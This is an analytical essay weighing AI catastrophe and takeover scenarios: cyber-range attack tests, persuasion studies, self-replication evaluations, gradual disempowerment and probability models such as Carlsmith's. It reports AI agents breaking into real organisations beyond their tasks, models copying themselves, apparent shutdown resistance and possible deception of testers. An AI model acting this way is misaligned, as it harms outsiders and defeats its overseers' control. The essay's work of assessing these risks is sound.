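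|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
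| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Across its ten runs in April, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps but finished the attack only three times. In a long chain, small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often an agent finishes. If the steps were independent and the agent could not retry, it would finish 27 per cent of its runs with a 96 per cent success rate at each step, and 52 per cent with a 98 per cent rate. Real agents do retry, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help to explain how a slightly better version of a model can finish twice as often.

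Cooling Tower imitates a site with industrial control equipment, so it is the closest of the three to the grid example. In April the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later the newer version finished three runs, so any scenario that had treated the April failure as a barrier would have needed rewriting.

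The first two networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy removed some of those limits. Its designers gave it stronger security and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours in the fastest run. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

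The test also had important limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no person or AI system was responding to the attack, that the network was small and had no real users, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for networks like this one, where more time or better tools might improve the models' performance, but the results don't establish a minimum for what the models could do against a company whose security staff are watching.

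Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations, makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If so, scenarios that depend on ordinary companies keeping attackers out are less plausible.

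These tests support a step in which an AI agent is told to take over a company's computers and does so while nobody is actively defending them. They don't address The Daily Wire's claim that most critical infrastructure has no physical connection to the internet, because the models always started with a connection to the network. The results also fall far short of every endpoint in the table of outcomes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet, but even in that scenario the harm Gulf News describes is billions of dollars in damage.

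### Persuading people

RAND's requirements include the ability to persuade or deceive, and the Existential Risk Observatory imagines an AI that manipulates whole populations until they stop resisting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a more modest kind of persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

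The AI models moved people's ratings about 14 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. After further coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they reached only 9.7 points.

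In the other experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to its speed and the length of its replies. AI replied in under a second with almost 300 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

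Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children were no more generous in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

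So the well-supported step is that AI can change strangers' opinions in a single text conversation more than skilled people can. Thomas Larsen's suggestion that an AI might trick someone into making and releasing a virus requires much more than that, because the person would have to do difficult and suspicious work for weeks. People's willingness to give up 21 pence is weak evidence about whether anyone would do this.

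The Observatory's scenario requires beliefs to stay changed, and 1.9 points after several months is far from control of a population. But the experiments don't show what happens when people talk to the same AI system every day for years, as some already do. Evidence on repeated conversations would support the Observatory's step better than evidence of a larger effect from one conversation, which could still fade.

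### Copying itself to other computers

Switching off a data centre won't stop an AI system that has already copied itself elsewhere, so many scenarios include a self-replication step. AISI divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's own files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. It wrote 20 tasks to test these parts. Across 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

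Within those averages, the models did best at early tasks such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. A system that fails at the last stage hasn't replicated, however well it did on the others. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified, that the models would probably have failed in real conditions, and that it found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

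By May 2026, researchers had combined the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes AI models completing the whole process against simple targets. According to the paper, current systems may lack a lasting motive to do this on their own initiative, although people could deliberately launch them.

A scenario can therefore assume that an AI system can copy itself to a poorly protected computer, but not yet that the copies would survive. A large model needs expensive hardware, and the hardware's owner would notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill. The scenario has to explain how the copies stay hidden or paid for while people search for them. The ability to replicate is also a poor reason to think that a system would try to.

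### What the intrusions of 2026 change

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents under test entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* discuss these incidents. They provide a precedent for scenarios in which an AI agent goes beyond its task and acts against outsiders, a step that critics could previously call speculative.

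This helps explain a disagreement that Business Today relays from MIT Technology Review. One contributor sees no realistic pathway from today's capabilities to AI killing everyone, while another notes that some developments people once dismissed as speculative have become increasingly plausible. Both could be right, because individual steps can become more plausible without the whole pathway becoming realistic.

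As in the earlier example of AI-caused blackouts, becoming surer of one step adds little to the probability of a scenario whose other steps are very unlikely. The incidents might also be evidence for some of those other steps, since an agent that exceeds its task in one setting may do so in others, but the scenario's writer has to argue for each connection.

Evidence against a step can matter more than evidence for it, because a scenario fails if one of its necessary steps is shown to be impossible. Tests of existing models can rarely show this, since a better model may pass next year. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was evidence about that model's abilities, but it didn't indicate whether its successors would fail too.

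### Steps with little or no evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check so far. The researchers took eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, from published threat models and assessed 19 studies of them. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment.

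They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies conflicted, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible". None reached "highly plausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean unlikely. The ratings also depend on the raters. A stricter reading would lower five of the six weakly plausible properties to speculative, and a more generous one could raise strategic deception and agency to highly plausible.

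The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the ratings leave out the network attacks and persuasion experiments of 2026. A newer list might well give stronger ratings for persuasion and replication. A more lasting problem is that no study did well on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think this may be impossible to fix responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be irresponsible to release an AI system onto the internet to test whether people could get rid of it.

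For similar reasons, experimenters usually remove barriers. The biology participants already had a laboratory, and the simulated companies had no security staff. This is a sensible way to find out what AI can do, but it means evidence about AI's abilities is building up faster than evidence about whether the barriers would work.

Research on what AI systems are inclined to do is still sparse, which is partly why Uuk and colleagues concentrate on capabilities. One of the studies they assessed put 16 models in staged crises and found some behaviour that looked like resistance to being shut down. However, the set-up made a harmful action the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

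Even firm evidence that AI systems resist shutdown would not show that any of them aims to cause human extinction, which is the first of RAND's four requirements. Soares describes a route to extinction through indifference, which would also need separate evidence that an AI system has a goal that leads it to transform the planet.

These experiments also don't test whether AI could run industry without people. They took place in a chat window, on a computer network or in a laboratory where humans did all the physical work, and people kept the electricity on. An AI system that outlives humanity would have to operate and repair power stations, mines and chip factories, including the machines that make spare parts, and success at 32 steps of a network attack is almost no evidence that it could.

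If an AI system hacks well in one test and persuades well in another, those results don't show that it would combine the two skills over several months in pursuit of one goal while people tried to stop it. Uuk and colleagues decline to merge their eight ratings into an overall rating for loss of control, because there is no validated model of how the rated properties combine, and nobody knows whether all eight together would be enough to produce it.

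Tests of whether an AI system can deceive, hack or copy itself also leave out what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems until effective oversight becomes impractical. The grid company takes a step of this kind when it dismisses its engineers, and the tests don't show how likely a company is to do that.

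## Gradual pathways with no decisive event

Passive loss of control has no obvious date, so it fits Chin's event-based flowcharts poorly. Two refereed papers describe gradual pathways in other ways. One describes harms that build up until a trigger causes total collapse, and the other describes a pathway with no trigger.

### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Chin's sudden pathway is an example. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each at first affecting only part of society. These disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes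 a collapse from which it never recovers.

Kasirzadeh bases the distinction on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of something affect one another. The analysis follows four stages: a disturbance, its spread, a cascade in which failures cause further failures, and a sudden change in the whole system once it crosses a threshold. Much depends on feedbacks, chains of causes that lead back to where they started. A reinforcing feedback enlarges the original change, and a balancing one reduces it. In one reinforcing feedback she describes, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

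Her main example takes place in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack infrastructure. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is common in democracies too, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then:

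1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
3. People protest and riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems become serious ones, and the failures spread to healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
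6. Civilization collapses, possibly for good.

Under the hypothesis, a modest disturbance is enough once society has become fragile, but the trigger here is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which could cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. To show that the earlier harms matter, a writer would have to compare the outcome with that of the same attack on today's world. If today's world would recover within a year and the world of 2040 never would, the accumulated harms explain the difference. The comparison would also show which harms the scenario depends on. The pathogens, for instance, play no part in the six steps.

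The last step has the least support. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Tight connections explain why a crisis would reach everyone quickly, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic.

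### When society no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a pathway that needs neither a trigger nor an AI system that plans to take over. They argue that large social systems serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to function. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

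Companies need workers and have to pay them, and what workers buy influences what companies produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and their part in business decisions. Culture has also depended on people, since a group whose beliefs stopped it from feeding itself or raising children would not have lasted long. AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas could then spread without that limit. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have a reason to keep them reasonably content, but that reason weakens if AI provides the state's revenue, administration and security.

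Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Economic power influences politics and culture, and culture influences what people buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment without a prior catastrophe, the outcome covered by the last term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula. Kasirzadeh's example falls under the first term.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) appeared as a preprint in January. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main refereed conferences, published it under a different title as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a point of view. The title change makes the paper's publication status easy to get wrong.

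### What replaces the chain of events

For a gradual catastrophe with no decisive event, a writer can replace the list of events with the quantities that change, the feedbacks between them, a threshold, and the reason people can't recover after crossing it.

Many accounts give only the feedback loops, described in words. In *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper about AI and culture, a distorted culture produces distorted politics, which produces bad regulation of the economy, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Each link may be real, but the paper doesn't quantify any of them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is more exact about a much smaller case, one person and an AI adviser. Its central quantity is the probability that she does what the adviser recommends instead of what she would have done anyway. This probability rises as she uses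 the adviser and fades when she doesn't, so an adviser can use its influence to gain more. Because the rest of the model is explicit, a reader can notice that it leaves out the possibility that she uses the advice to form a plan of her own.

Sizes matter because a reinforcing feedback need not run away. Suppose that people lose an amount of influence L, and that the loss comes back round the loop as a further loss of g × L, then g² × L, and so on. If g is less than 1,

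Total loss = L / (1 − g)

If influence is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and the first loss is 10 points, a g of 0.2 gives a total loss of 12.5 points, so the feedback hardly matters. A g of 0.8 gives a total loss of 50 points. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left or something outside the loop stops them. All three cases fit the statement that the losses "reinforce each other", but only the last comes close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Balancing feedbacks reduce g. If public anger undoes enough of each loss to bring g down from 1.1 to 0.8, people lose 50 points of influence instead of all of it.

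Real societies don't have a constant g, and nobody has measured one for human influence. The formula still shows what a writer has to argue, which is that the reinforcing effects outweigh the balancing ones and continue to do so as things get worse.

### A state that stops needing taxpayers

The dependence of states on taxed human labour is a good feedback to try this on, because economists have measured part of it. The loop has four links:

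1. AI does more of the work, so wages make up a smaller share of national income.
2. The state gets a smaller part of its revenue from taxing wages.
3. The state has less reason to do what working people want.
4. It does less to protect their jobs and bargaining power, so AI takes over more of the work.

The link from wages to revenue is mostly arithmetic. Let s be labour's share of national income, t the tax rate on labour and k the tax rate on capital (machines, software, buildings and so on). Leaving other taxes aside,

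Part of revenue that comes from labour = t × s / (t × s + k × (1 − s))

With invented tax rates of 40 per cent on labour and 20 per cent on capital, this gives:

| Labour's share of national income | Revenue as a share of national income | Part of revenue that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 75% |
| 30% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 21% | 10% |

The state in the bottom row depends very little on workers, but it still collects as much money as before if AI has made the economy 52 per cent larger.

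Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate the early part of this change for the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. Whether the deficit rises or falls depends on a political choice about public services. If tax rates stay the same and services grow with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of value added (roughly, national income), almost entirely because income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital. If governments instead hold services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of value added.

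This is far from disempowerment, since wages rise in the main scenario and the model assumes that everyone still has a job. The model supports the first two links for a modest amount of automation but doesn't cover the others.

Governments could also tax AI more heavily. In the simulations of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), such a tax raises a good deal of money, despite the common objection that the tax base would shrink as soon as taxes rose. It does reduce output to about 78 per cent of the untaxed level, and the industry's response lowers revenue by 5 to 25 per cent. The remaining revenue makes a bankrupt state less likely, but the loop doesn't require one, because a state well funded by AI taxes would depend even less on workers.

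Most of the evidence for the third link comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to argue that governments with such income lose the incentive to look after their people, most of whom live in "abject poverty". The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly well off and receive generous benefits. However, they have little say in who governs them, which is closer to what disempowerment means. Norway also has large oil revenues but remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that a new source of revenue does less harm where institutions are already strong. One test would be whether established democracies become less responsive to their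 citizens as taxes on wages fund less of the budget.

The same paper recommends taxing AI use early, while governments still have a reason to help citizens. The money would be useful, but the tax could also make governments depend on AI revenue, which the paper warns against. That risk would depend on who controls the money. Payments that citizens receive as a legal right, through a fund the government can't easily raid, would leave them in a stronger position than payments the government can stop.

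The fourth link is the weakest, because a government that doesn't need workers has no particular reason to replace more of them. It might simply let companies replace them. People who lose their jobs also keep their votes, at least at first, and could use them to demand protection. Without this link, the effect runs in one direction instead of forming a loop, and it stops when automation stops.

A possible threshold is the point at which a general strike would no longer force a government to negotiate. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when the studios still needed them. A researcher could estimate which essential services in a given country would stop if half the workforce stayed at home, and how long the government could manage without them. If that period grew every year, the country would be approaching the threshold.

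The scenario then has to explain why people can't reverse the change. The most direct reason is automated police and soldiers, since governments have always needed people willing to put down revolts. But someone still commands those forces, so the scenario also has to explain why no later ruler in any country ever chooses to restore elections.

### Will institutions adapt?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a discussion forum, gives several reasons to think people would keep control. Even if nobody earned wages, people would own the machines and receive the income. If AI systems earned income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and are few enough to reach an agreement. A slow process also gives everyone time to understand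 the problem and respond. If AI systems do what their owners want, the more likely result is that a few people hold nearly all the power. The author guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection is strong against the claim that all humans lose influence, but weaker against the claim that nearly all do. The two outcomes need different explanations. Rentier states may show how ordinary citizens lose influence, but the rulers of those states keep theirs.

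*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, replies that such defences answer a worry about one system by relying on another. People who hear that workers will lose economic power say the state will redistribute income. When told that the state may stop serving people's interests, they say culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. The reply is fair, but showing that each defence could fail doesn't show that all of them would. Kulveit and colleagues do propose a shared cause, which is that the economy, the state and culture would all need people less.

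The critical notes also contain an attempt at a stronger version, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers. People come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Cautious people use AI less and start fewer companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. If cautious owners begin with half of all wealth and earn 3 per cent a year while everyone else earns 6, their share falls to about 19 per cent after fifty years, without a decisive event in any year. The difference in returns is invented, but economists could check whether a real one exists.

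In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both papers treat people as onlookers. He says the papers include only reinforcing feedbacks, give little attention to collective action and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although the EU, China and the United States already regulate it differently. He expects organised conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose out because of it.

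He somewhat overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself declines over time. But he is right about her example, in which nothing people do slows the process, and even citizens who resist surveillance only bring about more of it.

But resistance may not be enough. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Soldiers put down the revolt, and the machines remained in use. Workers later won shorter hours and safer factories largely because employers needed their labour and governments needed their votes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI removes much of this bargaining power, so past adaptation is a poor guide. Their argument is stronger for a society that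 has already automated most work than for the decades before, when people could still strike.

### An undefined threshold

Neither paper specifies where the point of no return lies. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of critical thresholds to other work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests ways to measure human influence but treats the threshold as an open question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain the difficulty. A company has managers and stated goals, so an observer can ask whether the managers still control it, but humanity as a whole has no managers or stated goals. The paper therefore defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This definition is sensible but doesn't give a numerical threshold.

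A threshold can exist even if no one knows exactly where it is. Climate scientists don't know precisely how much warming would commit the Greenland ice sheet to melting away, but they know that temperature is the quantity to watch and can give a range. Someone who describes gradual disempowerment should at least name the quantity to watch. One candidate is how long a government could withstand a general strike, though it wouldn't capture a loss of influence through culture.

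A vague threshold also makes it too easy to fit the evidence to the theory. Falling wages can be read as a sign that workers are losing power, and rising wages as a sign that people are too comfortable to notice what they are giving up. Protests can be said to lead governments to tighten surveillance, and a lack of protest can be read as a sign that citizens have stopped caring. On the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and mentioned rentier states as one of the few that the paper provides.

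A related objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. That explains why a simple model might be wrong, but a complex account that fits every outcome is no better. She also proposes simulating these feedbacks and checking the models against historical data, which is more promising because a simulation can fail that check.

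The tax loop could fail such a check. Suppose that over twenty years, taxes on wages come to fund a much smaller share of the budget in a dozen democracies, but their governments follow public opinion as closely as before and still give way to large strikes. That would be strong evidence against the third link, and a defender who said the effect was delayed would have to say by how long.

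## Putting probabilities on the steps

Twenty years of data on taxes and strikes could greatly raise or lower the estimated probability of the third link in that loop. To work out how that changes the probability of the whole scenario, a reader needs one rule for combining steps that must all happen and another for combining alternative routes, any one of which is enough.

### Steps and routes

All six steps of the grid example have to happen. If a reader gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then

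P(all six) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

So someone can find every step likely and still think that the scenario as a whole probably won't happen.

With alternative routes, the total is higher than any single figure. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by four independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance. It's easiest to work out the chance that all four fail and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

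Refuting one of the routes would still leave a probability of 14.3 per cent. Scott Alexander's story about the man in the bulletproof vest relies on the same arithmetic.

Both rules are easy to misuse when steps or routes depend on one another. An engineer who is asked how likely it is that equipment fails all over a grid in the same week might say 2 per cent, because she is thinking of a well-maintained grid. If an AI agent had hidden faults for five years, she might say 40 per cent. The second figure is the one to multiply, and using the first would make the scenario look twenty times less likely than she really thinks it is. (These numbers, like the others in this part, are invented.)

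A shared cause can change the answer for a whole chain. Suppose there is an even chance that society turns out to be careless with AI, in which case all six steps are certain, or careful, in which case each has a 60 per cent chance. Averaged over the two cases, each step still has an 80 per cent chance. But the chance of all six is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.52

which is twice the earlier figure.

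When several routes to catastrophe share a cause, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the routes were independent. Suppose all four routes need an AI system with a harmful goal, there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds one, and it would then have an even chance of succeeding by each route. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 9.4 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for independent routes.

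### A fault tree without numbers

A fault tree combines the two rules. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, a paper for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, drew such a tree for one kind of disaster. In it, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are and could dominate the world, and it then uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

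1. An AI system can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build the seed AI.
3. Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the AI from gaining its decisive advantage.
4. People try to give the AI safe goals and fail, or don't try.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Most of these branch further. People could build a seed AI to a new design, copy a whole human brain into a computer, or do it some other way. To copy a brain, someone would have to scan it, translate the scan into digital form and run the result. For condition 4, Barrett and Baum consider attempts that rely on mathematical proof, attempts to train the AI's goals while it grows, and any others. Each could go wrong because nobody makes the attempt, the theory is mistaken, the engineers make an error, an adversary interferes, or something else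 happens. Each failure could come before or during the AI's rapid improvement, so this part of the tree alone has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 boxes at the bottom.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the boxes of their tree, because many of the quantities are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They intend the tree to help people see what could happen and where a countermeasure would apply. Boards that review risky research, for example, would apply to the boxes about building a seed AI.

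Barrett and Baum are also unsure about some of the gates. In one version of condition 4, people build some safety measures into the AI beforehand and take others while it improves. The AI's goals might become unsafe only if both sets of measures fail, or the failure of either set might be enough. Barrett and Baum mark this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each set had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, an AND gate would give 9 per cent and an OR gate 51 per cent. An analyst with accurate estimates for both sets could therefore still get a badly wrong result by choosing the wrong gate.

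This happens easily, as the paper's treatment of containment shows. In one sentence, containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the measures to confine the resulting superintelligence do. In the next, the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* people fail to contain it. The second version makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays confined hasn't gained the advantage. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance, the first version gives a probability of 75 per cent and the second gives 25 per cent.

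Barrett and Baum's tree contains little about Marcus's question. They leave open what counts as a major catastrophe, except that the AI's dominance doesn't count by itself, and the tree has no boxes for how the AI would cause one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did assign probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

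| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
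| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Modest changes to several premises could explain the rise, since adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12 per cent. Subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs give results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

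His reasons for the individual figures are more useful than the total. On premise 3, he thinks completely ridding such a system of unintended power-seeking would be very difficult, since current training methods select for good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it. But he adds that a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and that ordinary tests should reveal many problems unless the system deceives its testers. On premise 4, he expects accidents causing less than a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina) to come first and give people a chance to respond.

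Premise 5 covers the range from damage equal to six hurricanes to the end of human control, so it must include almost everything that RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory disagree about. Carlsmith discusses the means an AI system might use, including hacking, money, automated factories, paid or deceived people, and weapons, but he doesn't give any of them a separate probability. Anyone turning his argument into a scenario would first have to split this premise into smaller steps. The premise ends in disempowerment, so the 5 per cent isn't an estimate of the probability of human extinction.

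Carlsmith warns of three problems with a calculation like this:

- It's hard to imagine really learning that the earlier premises are true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are.
- People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so the total falls as the list grows. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent can't get more than 35 per cent from ten premises, or 12 per cent from twenty. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.
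- The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives.

To check for the second problem, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, which he put at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, for a product of 4.6 per cent. He also wrote versions in which he estimated humanity's chances of being fine, and those agree with the original. But by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he admits that the exercise isn't much of a safeguard. Because of the third problem, he treats the result as a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the list.

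A critic can dispute one premise without disputing the others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would nearly all find power useful and so pursue it. He argues that the case for catastrophe from power-seeking needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. In Carlsmith's scheme, this objection bears mainly on premises 3 and 4. Because Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities together, a reader who agreed with Thorstad and lowered premise 3 from 40 per cent to 4 per cent would also divide the overall probability by ten, to about half a per cent.

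### Four ways to survive

People who read a long argument for disaster tend to look for the weakest step. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, think that optimists should have to defend a story of their own. They start from a short argument, which is that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which this could turn out to be wrong:

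1. **Technical plateau:** the science proves too difficult, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
3. **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

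One success is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(destroyed) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails) × P(3 fails) × P(4 fails)

where each probability assumes that the earlier ways have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary readers. The middle columns show the chance each reader gives to each way of surviving.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
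|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

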